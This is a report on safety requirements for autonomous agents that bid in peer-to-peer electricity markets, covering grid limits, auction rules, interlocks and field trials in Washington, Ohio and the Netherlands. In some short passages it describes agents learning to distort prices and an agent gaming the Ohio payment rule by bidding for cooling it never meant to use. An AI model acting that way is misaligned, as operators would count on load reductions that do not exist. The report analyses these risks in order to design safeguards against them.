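# Safety requirements for autonomous agents that trade electricity in peer-to-peer markets

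## How electricity is traded locally and what the grid must withstand

Peer-to-peer electricity trading is the sale of electricity between grid users, usually through a software platform and over the public grid. For example, a household with solar panels can sell its surplus power to a household down the street. Prices can change every 15 minutes, too often for most people to follow, so software does the bidding. A bidding agent is a program that decides the price, quantity or timing of an electricity bid with little or no human involvement. In many designs, it also controls the battery or car charger that supplies or uses the traded electricity.

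Because of that control, a bidding agent can do physical as well as financial harm. An agent that discharges a battery at the wrong moment can help to overload a transformer. Thousands of agents reacting to the same price can change demand fast enough to disturb the wider grid, where one disconnection or overload may cause the next (a cascading failure). Agents can also distort prices, either because their owners designed them to or because they learned to in training. Much of the evidence on these dangers comes from simulations and from related fields such as transactive energy, which uses prices and automated bids to coordinate devices that produce, store or consume electricity. Little of it comes from real peer-to-peer markets where autonomous agents trade.

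Households have a reason to trade locally because retailers charge much more for a kilowatt-hour than they pay for one. In Queensland, the feed-in tariff, the price a household gets for its surplus, was about 11 cents, while the average retail price was 20.3 cents off-peak and 25.6 cents at peak (Azim, Pourmousavi and colleagues, *Feasibility Study of Financial P2P Energy Trading in a Grid-tied Power Network*, 2019). A sale between neighbours at 15 cents leaves both better off.

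### Balance, frequency and feeder limits

Wires store almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment, and frequency shows whether it does. NERC, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the North American high-voltage grid, explains the link in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). All the generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, and their common speed sets the frequency, nominally 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. The generators speed up when supply exceeds demand and slow down when supply falls short.

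Small mismatches are normal, and some correct themselves. As frequency falls, electric motors draw less power and governors, the speed controllers on most generating units, raise output. Grid operators then adjust generation, and sometimes demand, to return the frequency to its nominal value. One home battery has no visible effect on frequency, but 100,000 batteries that start discharging together at 5 kilowatts each add 500 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power-station unit.

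Frequency is practically the same across a whole interconnection, so it can't be used to judge conditions on one street. Local limits apply to the feeder, a power line that serves a group of customers from a substation. Its voltage must stay within a band, and its current must stay below what its wires and transformers can carry without overheating. American homes have a nominal voltage of 120 volts, and the actual voltage may range from 114 to 126, according to the US Department of Agriculture's guide *Bulletin 1724D-113*. The *Engineering Handbook* (2024) of PacifiCorp, a western US utility, lists the same normal range and a wider one of 110 to 127 volts.

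Exports push voltage up. A standard approximation, which *Distributionally Fair Peer-to-Peer Electricity Trading* (2025) uses for its network model, is

v_n ≈ v_up − 2(rP + xQ)

Here v_n is the square of the voltage at a customer's point on the line, and v_up is the square of the voltage one step closer to the substation. The line between them has resistance r and reactance x. P is the power that flows towards the customer, and Q is reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work. When a household consumes power, P is positive and its voltage is a little lower than the voltage upstream. When it exports power, P is negative and its voltage rises. If the line has a resistance of 0.1 ohm, no reactive power and 124 volts at the upstream end, a household that exports 3 kilowatts raises its voltage to about 126.4 volts, just over the American upper limit.

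Solar panels on the same street produce power at the same time, which adds to the strain on the local grid. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Dynamic Operating Envelope Policy in the National Electricity Market* (2022) describes networks that reach capacity around midday, when rooftop output peaks and demand is typically low. Network companies used to respond with costly upgrades or with fixed, often low export limits that applied even when the network had spare capacity.

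### The contract and the current

*Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Electricity Markets for Low Voltage Networks* (2024) treats a peer-to-peer sale as a small bilateral contract in which one party agrees to put a quantity of electricity on the grid and the other agrees to take the same quantity off. The contract does not direct the seller's electricity to the buyer. The current flows according to the network's voltages and resistances, often into the nearest running appliance. Two people can therefore trade with little or no physical connection between them, as *Distributionally Fair Peer-to-Peer Electricity Trading* points out, provided that total flows stay within the network's limits. The survey *Peer-to-Peer Trading in Electricity Networks* (2020) separates a virtual layer, where people agree and pay, from a physical layer of wires, and warns that payment does not guarantee physical delivery.

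European law treats energy sharing in much the same way. Energy sharing is closely related to peer-to-peer trading, and involves customers transferring to each other the right to use renewable electricity. The European Commission's *Implementation Package* (2026) describes it as the "administrative matching" of what one customer injects and another withdraws within the same settlement period, and distinguishes this from transporting electricity. It adds that congestion comes mainly from the spread of small generators, and much less from the sharing arrangements between customers.

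When a solar panel would have exported its power anyway, a local trade changes the buyer's and seller's bills but not the flows on the grid. A battery that discharges because its agent found a buyer does change the flows, since the energy would otherwise have stayed in the battery. The danger a local market poses to a feeder therefore depends largely on how many devices behave differently because of it.

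Azim and colleagues simulated what can happen when a market matches trades without checking the network's limits. They ran a simple matching rule for five households and applied the trades to a model of a Danish low-voltage network with 27 connection points. In one scenario, three sellers on the same feeder exported 3.7, 4.2 and 3.5 kilowatts at once. Voltage at one seller's connection point exceeded the Queensland limit, and three other points came very close to it. Modern solar inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, reduce their output when voltage is high. The seller then delivers less than it sold and pays a penalty. Azim and colleagues note that the same surplus can also raise voltage when households sell it at the feed-in tariff, so the simulation is better evidence that a financially sound trade can be physically impossible than that peer-to-peer trading itself causes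 high voltage.

The contracts also did not account for energy losses. A 5-kilowatt purchase from the next connection point lost 0.02 kilowatts, and the same purchase from a distant seller lost 0.48 kilowatts. Neither party paid for these losses. Across eight simultaneous trades, they came to 4.1% of the power exchanged, which would cost the grid company an estimated $2,200 to $2,700 a year on this small network.

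### Who does what

The household owns the devices and has the most to gain or lose on its bill. Engineers often call it a prosumer because it both produces and consumes electricity. The platform collects bids, matches them and arranges payment. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1711* (2024) explicitly allows customers to settle payments directly or automate them through a peer-to-peer trading platform. The retailer still sells the household any electricity the local market cannot supply, and usually buys any surplus the household cannot sell there.

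An aggregator is a company that controls many small devices and offers them to a market as one resource. The distribution operator runs the local, lower-voltage grid and must keep voltage and current within limits, whatever market participants agree among themselves. Aggregators typically control devices without considering the network's limits and lack the data to model it, according to IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2021). They obey a fixed cap at each customer's connection, which in much of Australia was 5 kilowatts per phase. A household's bidding agent on a peer-to-peer platform has as little information about the network as an aggregator, or less.

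Australian network companies have begun to replace the fixed cap with an operating envelope, the range of power that a customer may import or export at a given time. In *On the calculation and use of dynamic operating envelopes*, Australia's renewable energy agency, ARENA, defines the envelope by what the network can accommodate before it breaches a physical or operational limit. The distribution operator calculates the envelope, which applies at the customer's connection point. *The fairness in dynamic operating envelope executive summary*, from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), reports that customers in South Australia can already sign up for one. They can export more for most of the year but must accept tighter limits when the network is short of capacity.

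### Three kinds of bidding agent

The oldest kind of agent follows fixed rules. *Multi-Agent Coordination in the Electricity Grid, from Concept towards Market Introduction* (Kok, 2010) describes PowerMatcher, a Dutch system that has run in several field trials. Each device has an agent, which submits a curve showing how much power the device would consume at every possible price, with production as a negative number. Intermediate programs add up the curves of groups of devices, and an auctioneer program looks for the price at which total supply equals total demand. The agent for a gas generator, for example, offers nothing when the price is below the generator's running cost and full output otherwise.

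A battery's bid is harder to set because the battery has no fuel cost to base it on. Its agent estimates a low price and a high price from the market's recent history, charges the battery at full power below the low price, discharges it at full power above the high price, and otherwise does nothing. Anyone can read this rule and work out what the battery will do at a given price. But two batteries with the same estimator and the same price history will switch at the same moment.

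The next kind of agent learns its rules through reinforcement learning, in which software finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) used a very simple version as a point of comparison in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*. The agent chooses from a list of prices and keeps a running average of the reward each has earned. In most rounds it bids the price with the highest average, but with a small fixed probability it picks one at random. A seller's reward is 0 if it finds no buyer and otherwise rises from 0 at the feed-in tariff to 1 at the retail price.

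More elaborate agents replace the menu with a neural network. In *PowerMarketJax*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) used Belgian smart-meter data to train agents for 1,200 simulated households that trade in an auction every 15 minutes. Each agent observes its own battery's charge, its household's surplus or deficit, and the public retail and export prices. Its reward is profit and does not depend on the feeder's voltage, so training does not teach it to keep the voltage in range.

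Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also bid. Lotfi and colleagues gave one a short written prompt stating its role (buyer or seller), the feed-in tariff and retail price, the type of auction, and the model's own bids and rewards from the last ten rounds. It returned a price and a brief explanation. The model needs no training on the market in question, so it is easy to set up, but it is harder to check than a two-line rule. The explanation is more text from the same model, and a supervisor should not mistake it for a record of how the model arrived at the bid. If many households rent the same model from one supplier, an update by that supplier could change all their bidding at once.

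### The double auction

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both submit prices and a rule matches them. The platform ranks the bids from high to low and the asks from low to high, then pairs them off until the next bid is lower than the next ask. Everyone who trades does so at one clearing price. Lotfi and colleagues use a common formula for it:

P = k × (lowest accepted bid) + (1 − k) × (highest accepted ask)

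The number k, which lies between 0 and 1, determines where the price falls between the highest accepted ask and the lowest accepted bid. The price equals the ask at k = 0 and rises to the bid at k = 1, which is best for sellers.

Suppose three buyers and three sellers each want to trade 1 kilowatt-hour, and k is 0.5.

| Pair | Bid (cents) | Ask (cents) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 11 | trade |
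| 2 | 17 | 13 | trade |
| 3 | 14 | 16 | no trade |

The lowest accepted bid is 17 and the highest accepted ask is 13, so the price is 0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 13 = 15 cents. The remaining buyer buys from the retailer, and the remaining seller sells at the feed-in tariff.

A buyer in this small market can gain by bidding less than they are willing to pay. If the buyer who bid 17 had bid 15, the trade would still have gone through and the price would have dropped to 14. Kok argued that honest bidding is the best strategy for PowerMatcher's agents because no trader can move the price when there are many of similar size. That argument fails on a feeder with six traders, where a single bid can change the price.

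Other designs do not collect bids. In *Real-Time Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading for Multi-Microgrids* (2025), the operator announces a price, compares the resulting supply and demand, and repeats this with an adjusted price until the two match. Like the ranked auction, this procedure balances kilowatt-hours, but that alone does not protect any particular piece of equipment.

Suppose the two successful sellers are batteries that discharge only because of the trade, each delivering its kilowatt-hour at a steady 1 kilowatt for one hour. It is a sunny noon, and power is already flowing out of their street through a transformer that can carry only 1 kilowatt more. The market clears and both buyers get what they paid for, but the transformer is overloaded by 1 kilowatt. The grid's frequency does not reveal the overload, because a power station elsewhere has lowered its output by the 2 kilowatts the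 batteries add. At six in the evening, when power flows into the street, the same two trades would have reduced the load on the transformer.

A trading platform can prevent trades that would breach the network's limits if it has a model of the network. In the simulations of *Online distributed optimization for spatio-temporally constrained real-time peer-to-peer energy trading* (2025), a market without network limits accepted trades that pushed voltages out of range. With the limits in place, the market rejected some trades between the tenth and fifteenth hours and kept flows on the critical line within its rating. *Decentralized P2P Energy Trading under Network Constraints in a Low-Voltage Network* (2018) argued that local trading needs such limits because a completely decentralised market with no coordination compromises the network's operation.

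Operating envelopes can keep trades within network limits without giving the platform a network model. *Peer-to-Peer Energy Markets With Uniform Pricing* (Salehi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses them to split a feeder's limits into a separate limit for each household. The aim is fairness, since envelopes allow everyone to face one price. Otherwise, when a network limit binds, an efficient market can produce different prices at different addresses, and regulators may object.

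In the example, that protection raises the price of electricity. Australian network companies typically divide the available capacity equally, according to CSIRO, the national science agency, so each battery in the example may export at most 0.5 kilowatts. Together the batteries can now sell only 1 kilowatt-hour, all of which goes to the buyer bidding 19 cents. The buyer bidding 17 cents buys from the seller asking 16, whose house is behind another transformer. The clearing price becomes 0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 16 = 16.5 cents. The transformer stays within its rating, but the two buyers pay 1.5 cents more per kilowatt-hour, and a battery owner has a reason to want the limit removed.

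### Interlocks

An envelope has no effect unless something enforces it. Electropedia's *interlocking device* (2001), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a device that makes the operation of one piece of equipment depend on the condition, position or operation of another. For trading agents, it is useful to define an interlock somewhat more widely, as a limit or automatic action, enforced outside the bidding agent, that blocks or overrides an unsafe trade or device action. An instruction in the agent's own code to stay within the transformer's limits does not count, because whatever corrupts the agent's bidding may also corrupt that instruction.

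Physical interlocks act on the current or the equipment. Examples include fuses, circuit breakers, and inverters that cut their output when voltage rises. They work even if every computer on the platform has failed, but they respond only after a dangerous condition occurs, and a blown fuse may leave a whole street without power.

A market interlock acts on the trade. The platform might cap the price, suspend a participant whose bids look wrong, or refuse a match that would overload a line. In the example, it would cancel one of the two battery sales before any power flowed. A market interlock cannot stop a battery from discharging without a trade or discharging more than the amount sold.

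Software interlocks sit between the agent and the device. If the agent commands 1 kilowatt and the envelope allows 0.5, a separate controller passes on only 0.5. This is precise and does not affect the household's other trading, but it depends on up-to-date data, a working connection and a controller that the agent has no permission to change.

Each type fails in its own way, so the independence of the layers matters more than their number. Electropedia describes double-channel interlocks, in which either of two sets of sensors and equipment can prevent the unsafe state alone. A platform check and a home controller that rely on the same faulty meter would not meet that standard.

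### What each kind of evidence can show

Field trials show how real devices and households behaved, usually under supervision and with a few hundred taking part at most. Mathematical models can prove that a bidding rule becomes unstable under stated assumptions, but not that a given feeder meets those assumptions. Recorded disturbances show that a failure can happen to real equipment, even where no trading agent was involved. Experiments with learning agents show what software can learn to do for profit, though Pan and colleagues warn against using their trained agents' behaviour to predict what real participants will do. Data from operating markets record manipulation by firms with real money at stake, mostly in markets far larger than a neighbourhood. Legal texts set out who must do what, but provide little evidence of whether anyone complies. Tests of safeguards come closest to showing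 what works in practice, but they cover only the faults and attacks that the testers thought to try.

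## Field trials in the Pacific Northwest and the Netherlands

In 2006, a decade before the Brooklyn Microgrid drew attention to trading between neighbours, two research laboratories were using software to bid for electricity on behalf of thermostats, pumps and generators. They were the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington State, and the Energy research Center of the Netherlands (ECN), which built PowerMatcher. Households in these trials did not trade with one another, and in most of the trials a central program calculated one price and every device responded to it. But the bids switched real equipment on and off, which is rare in studies of peer-to-peer trading.

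### The Olympic Peninsula market

The long power lines that supply the Olympic Peninsula, in Washington State, have little spare capacity, and planners worried that they might not carry enough power in a very cold winter. *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects* (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007) describes an attempt to manage that kind of shortage with prices. From April 2006 to March 2007, a market that cleared every five minutes coordinated equipment in 112 homes, five municipal water pumps, two diesel backup generators, a small gas turbine and an office building.

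Only about 30 of the homes had thermostats that bid. The others paid a fixed price, paid prices that depended on the time of day, or served as a control group. Every household kept paying its normal utility bills. The project gave each household outside the control group a separate account, charged its electricity use against that account at the trial's prices, and paid out the remainder every quarter. The payments came to roughly $150 per household over the trial.

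The equipment was spread across several towns, so the team added up its readings as if one feeder served all of it. They capped this imaginary feeder's imports at 1,500 kilowatts until late September, 500 until early December, and 750 for the rest of the winter. Because the feeder was imaginary, a market failure would not have overheated any real cable.

A resident with a bidding thermostat made two choices: a desired temperature, and a comfort setting on a scale from maximum economy to maximum comfort. Software did the rest. For a home with air conditioning, it repeated these steps every five minutes:

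1. Measure the indoor temperature, T.
2. Calculate a bid: P_bid = P_avg + (T − T_set) × kσ / D
3. Send the bid to the market and receive the clearing price, P_clear.
4. Move the thermostat's target to T_new = T_set + (P_clear − P_avg) × D / (kσ)

P_avg and σ are the average and standard deviation of the market price over the previous 24 hours, and T_set is the desired temperature. D is how many degrees the comfort setting allows the house to deviate from T_set, and k controls how steeply the bid rises as the temperature moves away from T_set.

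Suppose the resident wants 73°F and will tolerate 78°F, so D is 5, and the comfort setting makes k equal to 2. The price has averaged $50 per megawatt-hour (5 cents per kilowatt-hour) with a standard deviation of $10. If the house is at 75.5°F, the software bids 50 + 2.5 × 20 / 5 = $60. If the market clears at $55, the target moves to 74.25°F, which is cooler than the house, and the air conditioner runs. If it clears at $70, the target moves to 78°F and the air conditioner stays off. For heating, the signs reverse, and the software bids more when the house is colder.

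The resident never has to say what electricity is worth. A price counts as high or low only relative to prices over the last 24 hours, so the same rule works in cheap and expensive months.

Water heaters had no temperature reading to base a bid on. Instead, whenever the price rose above the daily average, each heater's software drew a random number to decide whether to switch off. At a medium comfort setting, a heater had a 34% chance of switching off when the price was one standard deviation above average. A useful side effect was that identical heaters facing the same price did not all switch off at once.

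A central program cleared the market by ranking bids and offers. Demand from lights, refrigerators and other equipment outside the project's control was entered at $9,999 per megawatt-hour, which represented an infinite price. Power from outside was available up to the feeder's limit at about the regional wholesale price. Beyond that limit, only local generators could supply more, at several hundred dollars per megawatt-hour. As long as demand stayed below the limit, the local price matched the wholesale price. When demand reached the limit, the price rose until thermostats with low bids dropped out and, if that did not reduce demand enough, until a generator started. A house that lost in one round drifted further from its desired temperature and bid more in the next, so the houses shared the discomfort.

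### How well the limit held

Imports exceeded the limit once in more than 100,000 clearings. This happened during a five-minute interval in the autumn, when the uncontrolled load alone was greater than the available supply. The price rose to $9,999, and the feeder carried 520 kilowatts, 4% more than its limit of 500.

This record is less impressive than it looks because many of the generators existed only as software. At the autumn peak, the market matched 901 kilowatts of demand with supply, although the feeder could import only about 500. Generators covered the rest, but the only real one on the supply side was the 30-kilowatt gas turbine. The two diesel generators were also real, but they could only take their own buildings off the grid. On an actual feeder without the simulated generators, higher prices would have had to cut demand by several hundred more kilowatts, and the controllable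 appliances in the bidding homes totaled about 75 kilowatts.

The other weakness was communication. On average, the project received between 55% and 80% of the data it expected from the homes, depending on the group, and 67% from the homes that bid. If a meter had not reported in the five minutes before a clearing, the software left that home out of the feeder's load. The market therefore kept only the reported load under the limit, although a real feeder also has to carry the load of homes whose internet connection is down.

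Hammerstrom and colleagues estimate that price control cut the highest load by about 5% in winter, under a 750-kilowatt limit, and by up to 20% in autumn, under a 500-kilowatt limit. When they count the generators as well, the average weekly peak on the feeder falls by 19% and almost 30%, respectively. They estimated the baseline for all these figures by working out from each device's bid what it would have done at an average price, rather than by measuring another year. In the summer, when the limit never came into play, the same method showed a 5% increase in peak load that they could not explain. The winter estimate is no larger than that anomaly, so the autumn result is more convincing.

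The response also shrank in severe cold. In the first week of December, few homes were warm enough to wait for a cheaper interval, so demand stayed close to what it would have been without the market. When the team raised the limit that Friday, demand ran above the baseline for nearly half a day while the heating caught up.

The thermostats also preheated homes, although nobody had designed them to. Prices were usually lowest in the early morning, so homes heated up then. During the tightest period, these homes used 14.2 kilowatt-hours a day for heating and cooling, against a baseline of 12.2, and their average heating and cooling peak was 0.9 kilowatts instead of 0.8. The peak had moved to an hour when the feeder had spare capacity. This was harmless with 30 homes, but if most homes on a feeder followed the same rule, the cheap hours could become the new peak.

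The load from homes on time-of-day prices jumped at the start and end of each peak period because every home changed its settings at the same time. Hammerstrom and colleagues warn that such jumps could harm the grid. Bidding thermostats produced a smoother load, partly because each house was at a different temperature.

Several of the project's failures were ordinary software faults. Problems with the thermostat controls left the bidding homes without price control in April 2006. An error in processing bids kept both diesel generators switched off that September. An early fault in the water-heater controls had the most lasting effect, because several residents turned price control off and did not return to the more aggressive settings after the team fixed the fault.

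The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the region's transmission grid, called the project a success but did not treat it as a replacement for conventional equipment. Its consultant, Preston Michie, wrote that demand response would need to reach several hundred megawatts before it could do much for the reliability of such a large system. At about 1 kilowatt per home, that would take hundreds of thousands of homes. Nobody knew how quickly the equipment would fail or residents would lose interest, so Michie expected the operator would have to keep redundant capacity until this was known.

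### Real bills in Ohio

PNNL used nearly the same thermostat rule in the gridSMART project of AEP Ohio, an electric utility. *AEP Ohio gridSMART Demonstration Project Real-Time Pricing Demonstration Analysis* (Widergren, Subbarao and colleagues, 2014) covers about 200 participating homes from June to September 2013. This time the project used four real feeders, each with its own double auction every five minutes, which served about 2,000 households in all. The state regulator had approved the tariff, so the market's prices determined what participants actually paid. The utility promised that nobody's annual bill would be higher than under the flat rate, according to *Customer Engagement in AEP gridSMART Residential Transactive System* (2014).

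The Ohio design also changed who gains from a shortage. When a feeder reached its limit and the price rose, participants got back the extra they had paid because of congestion. Homes whose air conditioners lost the auction received an additional payment for using less power.

To test the system, staff created 96 artificial shortages, most of them lasting two or four hours. Each time, they set the feeder's limit 10% below its current load, but the air conditioners in the project made up far less than 10% of that load. Widergren and colleagues give the example of a feeder that carries 3,000 kilowatts, of which only 100 can respond. Switching off every participating air conditioner would not have met the target, so the price went straight to its cap. At all other times it stayed at the level set by the wholesale market. The Ohio trial therefore never tested whether a double auction can find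 a price in between that removes just enough load, as it is supposed to.

It did measure how much participants' load fell at a very high price. Fifteen minutes into a shortage, their load had fallen by an average of 8.6% relative to a control group, give or take about 4 percentage points. In four-hour tests on hot afternoons, the initial drop was 22.5% and shrank by nearly 5 percentage points an hour. The uncertainty in that initial drop was 23 points, so the estimate is very rough.

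The most instructive failure arose because the bidding formula used the average and standard deviation of the previous 24 hours' prices. A test pushed the price to around $1,000 per megawatt-hour, which raised both figures. For the next day, ordinary prices were low by comparison, and air conditioners cooled homes below the temperatures that residents had chosen. On days without tests, participating homes used 1.9% more electricity than the control group. Widergren and colleagues estimated that they would have used 5.3% less without this overcooling, but that correction is larger than the resulting saving. In their simulations, the saving was 1.2%.

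A short emergency can therefore distort demand long after it ends, and so could a false price. Anyone who pushed the price up for two hours, by manipulation or by mistake, would also influence what every agent with this kind of memory did the next day.

The agents also sent the market wrong quantities. An installer had estimated each air conditioner's power from a look-up table, and most units drew more than the figure in their bids. In Ohio this did not affect the price, which was always at one extreme or the other. In a market with enough participants to set a price in between, the auction would clear at the wrong point. If it accepted bids for 500 kilowatts and the winning equipment drew 600, the feeder could exceed its limit even though the load in the market's figures was within it.

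The trial was too small to change a feeder's peak noticeably, so the figures for larger programmes come from simulation. With 35% of homes taking part, the simulated load fell by about 5% during a 3.5-hour regional peak and by nearly 8% during a two-hour peak on the feeder. Widergren and colleagues call this close to a best case, because the simulated operator knew in advance when each peak would come. Even so, the market lagged behind changes in the other homes' load. Demand rebounded when the shortage ended, and most air conditioners did not return to normal until 10 p.m., seven hours after the event began.

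### Forecasts in the Pacific Northwest Smart Grid Demonstration

The thermostats in Washington and Ohio reacted to the current price. That is a poor basis for running a battery, which may do better to wait for a higher price in the evening. The Pacific Northwest Smart Grid Demonstration, which involved 11 utilities in five states, gave devices forecasts. Greentech Media's *Results From the World’s Biggest Transactive Energy Test* describes this as a key difference from the two earlier projects.

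The system had no auctioneer. It divided the grid into nodes, which exchanged signals every five minutes and communicated only along the paths that electricity takes through the grid (IEEE Electrification Magazine, 2016). A node sent its downstream neighbours a price forecast, and they sent back a forecast of how much power they would use. If the price forecast showed an expensive evening, a utility's node could plan to discharge batteries then and report a lower evening load. The node upstream could then lower its price forecast. PNNL later compared a consensus method of this kind with Ohio's double auction.

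Forecasts give devices time to prepare, but they also let errors spread. If one node overstates its evening load, its neighbours may forecast a shortage that never comes, and batteries farther along the network may reserve energy for that shortage.

The project team told Greentech Media that, with the data it had, it could verify that the price signal reflected grid conditions. The utilities' nodes also recommended the right type of change in load. These findings don't show how much load followed the recommendations. The Olympic Peninsula trial was smaller, but its clearing price directly determined whether a pump could run.

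PNNL later combined the two approaches in a design for a retail market run by the distribution operator. The operator collects bids from customers' devices and clears them in a double auction against a supply curve that includes substation limits and a forecast of the wholesale price. It then bids the resulting quantities into the day-ahead and real-time wholesale markets.

### PowerMatcher

In the American auctions, an agent such as an Olympic Peninsula thermostat bid one price for one quantity, whereas an agent in PowerMatcher, the Dutch system, sends a whole demand curve. Programs called concentrators add up these curves and pass the auctioneer's price back to the agents. Each agent then uses its own curve to find how much its device must consume or produce at that price.

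Suppose a cluster consists of a heat pump, a cold store and a small generator, each rated at 1 kilowatt (negative numbers are production):

| Price (cents) | Heat pump | Cold store | Generator | Total (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 to 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 to 14 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| above 14 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The cluster balances at any price between 11 and 14 cents, with the generator supplying the heat pump.

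An operator with a goal other than balancing supply and demand can add what Kok calls an objective agent. To relieve the local transformer by 1 kilowatt, this agent bids to buy 1 kilowatt at any price. Every total in the table rises by 1 kilowatt, and the cluster now balances only above 14 cents. The heat pump switches off, and the generator's output goes to the rest of the street.

An agent sends a new curve only when its device's situation has changed enough to matter, typically every few minutes or less often, and the auctioneer sends a new price only after a considerable change. Because the concentrators form a tree, doubling the number of devices adds only one more round of addition. Messages take longer to travel up and down the tree with each extra layer, but Kok argued that coordination within minutes is fast enough for balancing a company's trades or relieving a local transformer.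 It would be too slow to correct a sudden drop in frequency.

The first PowerMatcher trial ran for several months in the first half of 2006. Dutch electricity traders must submit a plan of what they will produce and consume, and they pay for deviations from it. Wind makes such plans unreliable. The trial combined 2.5 megawatts of wind power with a 6-megawatt plant producing heat and electricity, an emergency generator, a cold store and a heat pump. When the wind output strayed from the plan, the other agents adjusted to compensate, and deviations fell by 40–43%.

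The cold store and the heat pump were real but too small to make much difference beside the wind turbines, so the team used a simulation to scale each up a hundredfold, the cold store from 15 kilowatts to 1.5 megawatts and the heat pump from 0.8 kilowatts to 80. The 40% is therefore based on both measured and simulated behaviour. A hundred real cold stores would not all have been at the same temperature or opened their doors at the same time.

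**Micro-generators.** The second trial tried to reduce the load on a local transformer. It used household heating units that burn gas and produce about 1 kilowatt of electricity as they heat water. Thermostats normally start these units when the house needs heat, which may not be when local demand for electricity is high. In the trial, an objective agent monitored the load on the transformer and bid for more electricity when the load passed a safety level. This raised the price, and the units in the homes that most needed heat started first.

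In May 2007, this coordination reduced the peak by almost 30%, from about 7 kilowatts to 5. Ordinary thermostat control left the peak practically unchanged. *Field-Test Upscaling of Multi-Agent Coordination in the Electricity Grid* (Roossien, 2009) gives details that make the result look more modest. ECN and the gas company Gasunie had equipped ten homes, but mobile data links in remote areas were unreliable, and only five units ran without interruption. The homes did not share a transformer, so the team used a hypothetical one and based its load on a standard pattern of Dutch household demand.

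The month was also unusually warm, so the units only had to supply hot water, and each could store no more than 120 litres. On the day that Roossien describes, they heated much of it during the second of four peaks in demand. By the third and highest peak, the tanks could store little more heat, so the units could contribute less. The same problem occurs with batteries when an agent sells its stored energy in the first expensive hour and has none left for a more expensive one. Simulations of winter, when homes need heat all day, gave a peak reduction of up to 50%, but the trial began too late to check this.

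**PowerMatching City.** Both early trials pursued a single goal, but in practice goals can conflict. When power is cheap, for example, a trading company may want devices to consume more even though the local grid is full. PowerMatching City set out to test this conflict among households, a trader and a distribution operator. The plan covered about 30 homes and two laboratory sites, with some 100 devices, including heat pumps, solar panels, washing machines and electric cars. The first of the project's two phases connected 25 homes.

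Each home had its own small PowerMatcher, which combined the curves of all its devices before sending them on. The trader and the distribution operator could influence the price by submitting their own curves. This is an elegant way to weigh competing interests, but it treats a cable's limit as one more bid. If every heat pump on the street has to run, no price will reduce the load, and something other than the market has to protect the cable. Roossien mentions an alternative in which intermediate PowerMatchers enforce network limits and prices vary by location.

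For the years after 2010, Kok planned to turn the system into a commercial product with a software vendor and to work towards a standard communication protocol.

### The safeguards

In all the household trials, residents could overrule the software or set firm limits on it. On the Olympic Peninsula, a button on the thermostat cancelled the automatic response. Residents in Ohio could override the response until the next scheduled change or indefinitely. No more than about 5% of homes did so in any two-hour shortage, but the figure reached 10% in some of the four-hour ones. People overrode more often during peak hours, when reducing the load on the feeder mattered most. An override protects the resident but gives the feeder less relief, so an operator cannot count on the full response in a long emergency.

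Comfort limits work similarly. In Ohio, an air conditioner ran regardless of the price once the house passed its maximum temperature. In the Dutch heating plants that Kok describes, the price mattered only while the hot-water store was between set levels. Below an emergency level, both the generator and the ordinary heater had to run, and near the top, both had to stop to prevent overheating. Such limits are essential, but they are based on conditions in the house or the boiler, not on the feeder. When many homes reach them together, the market can no longer control the load.

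The trials also had fallbacks for lost communication. On the Olympic Peninsula, the home equipment stored its schedule and could work for some time without the internet. The Ohio system used a default wholesale price when the real one arrived late, and a home whose bid missed one auction could join the next. In the micro-generator trial, the ordinary thermostat took over, because ECN had learned the importance of a backup from an earlier test. These defaults kept people comfortable when individual homes dropped out. A communication failure across a whole street would be more dangerous, because every device the market had been holding back could return to normal operation at once on a feeder already at its limit.

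The operators of the Olympic Peninsula's water pumps demanded the strictest protection because they worried that an experiment in electricity pricing might leave too little water in the reservoirs to fight a fire. PNNL wired its controller in series with the existing one, so that its software could stop a pump but never start one. When the water fell below an agreed level, about three feet from full, the software stopped bidding to hold the pumps back. The operators could also take back control at any time, and often did. The first settings were so restrictive that the market had no measurable effect, and the water department agreed to loosen them only after several meetings.

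The wiring prevented unwanted starts, but it could not prevent a pump from staying off, which is the danger for a reservoir. Protection against that depended on PNNL's own software releasing the pump when the water fell, with a low-water alarm and the operators as backup. The team found that the reservoir fell too low while a pump waited out a ten-minute delay, which they had added to keep the pumps from switching on and off too quickly. They cut the delay to five minutes.

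Some of the other safeguards worked through the bidding. Diesel engines wear out quickly if they start and stop too often, so the generators' software changed its bids after each start to keep the engines running for at least half an hour. PowerMatcher also protected the transformer through a bid. Neither safeguard counts as an interlock, because a fault in the bidding software, or in the market that processes its bids, would also disable the protection.

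### Willing households and fixed rules

PNNL hoped to recruit 200 households on the Olympic Peninsula. After mailings, newspaper advertisements, a radio interview and two town-hall meetings, it had recruited 112. Participants had to own their homes and have broadband, and the city of Port Angeles reported that many were older people who had already used time-of-day prices elsewhere. Some early volunteers withdrew when they learned they would have to give up absolute control of their thermostat or water heater. Those who stayed were probably more patient with faults than the average customer.

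Households also had little reason to exploit the system. The project adjusted its payments to keep the average near the promised $150, so a household that found a way to profit might not have kept the full gain. More importantly, no household could rewrite its agent. Residents could change a comfort setting, but the formula set the price and an installer had entered the quantity.

The Ohio trial paid for an air conditioner to switch off when its bid was above the normal supply price but below the clearing price, and the payment grew with the quantity in the bid. The thermostat used a formula to set the bid from the temperature of the house. An agent free to choose its own bids could earn more by bidding for a large amount of cooling that the house did not need, at a price just too low to win. During a shortage, when the price was almost certain to hit the cap, it would be paid for switching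 off equipment that it never meant to run. A monthly ceiling on these payments would have limited the profit, but the operator would still have counted on a load reduction that did not exist.

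## Brooklyn Microgrid and later household trading schemes

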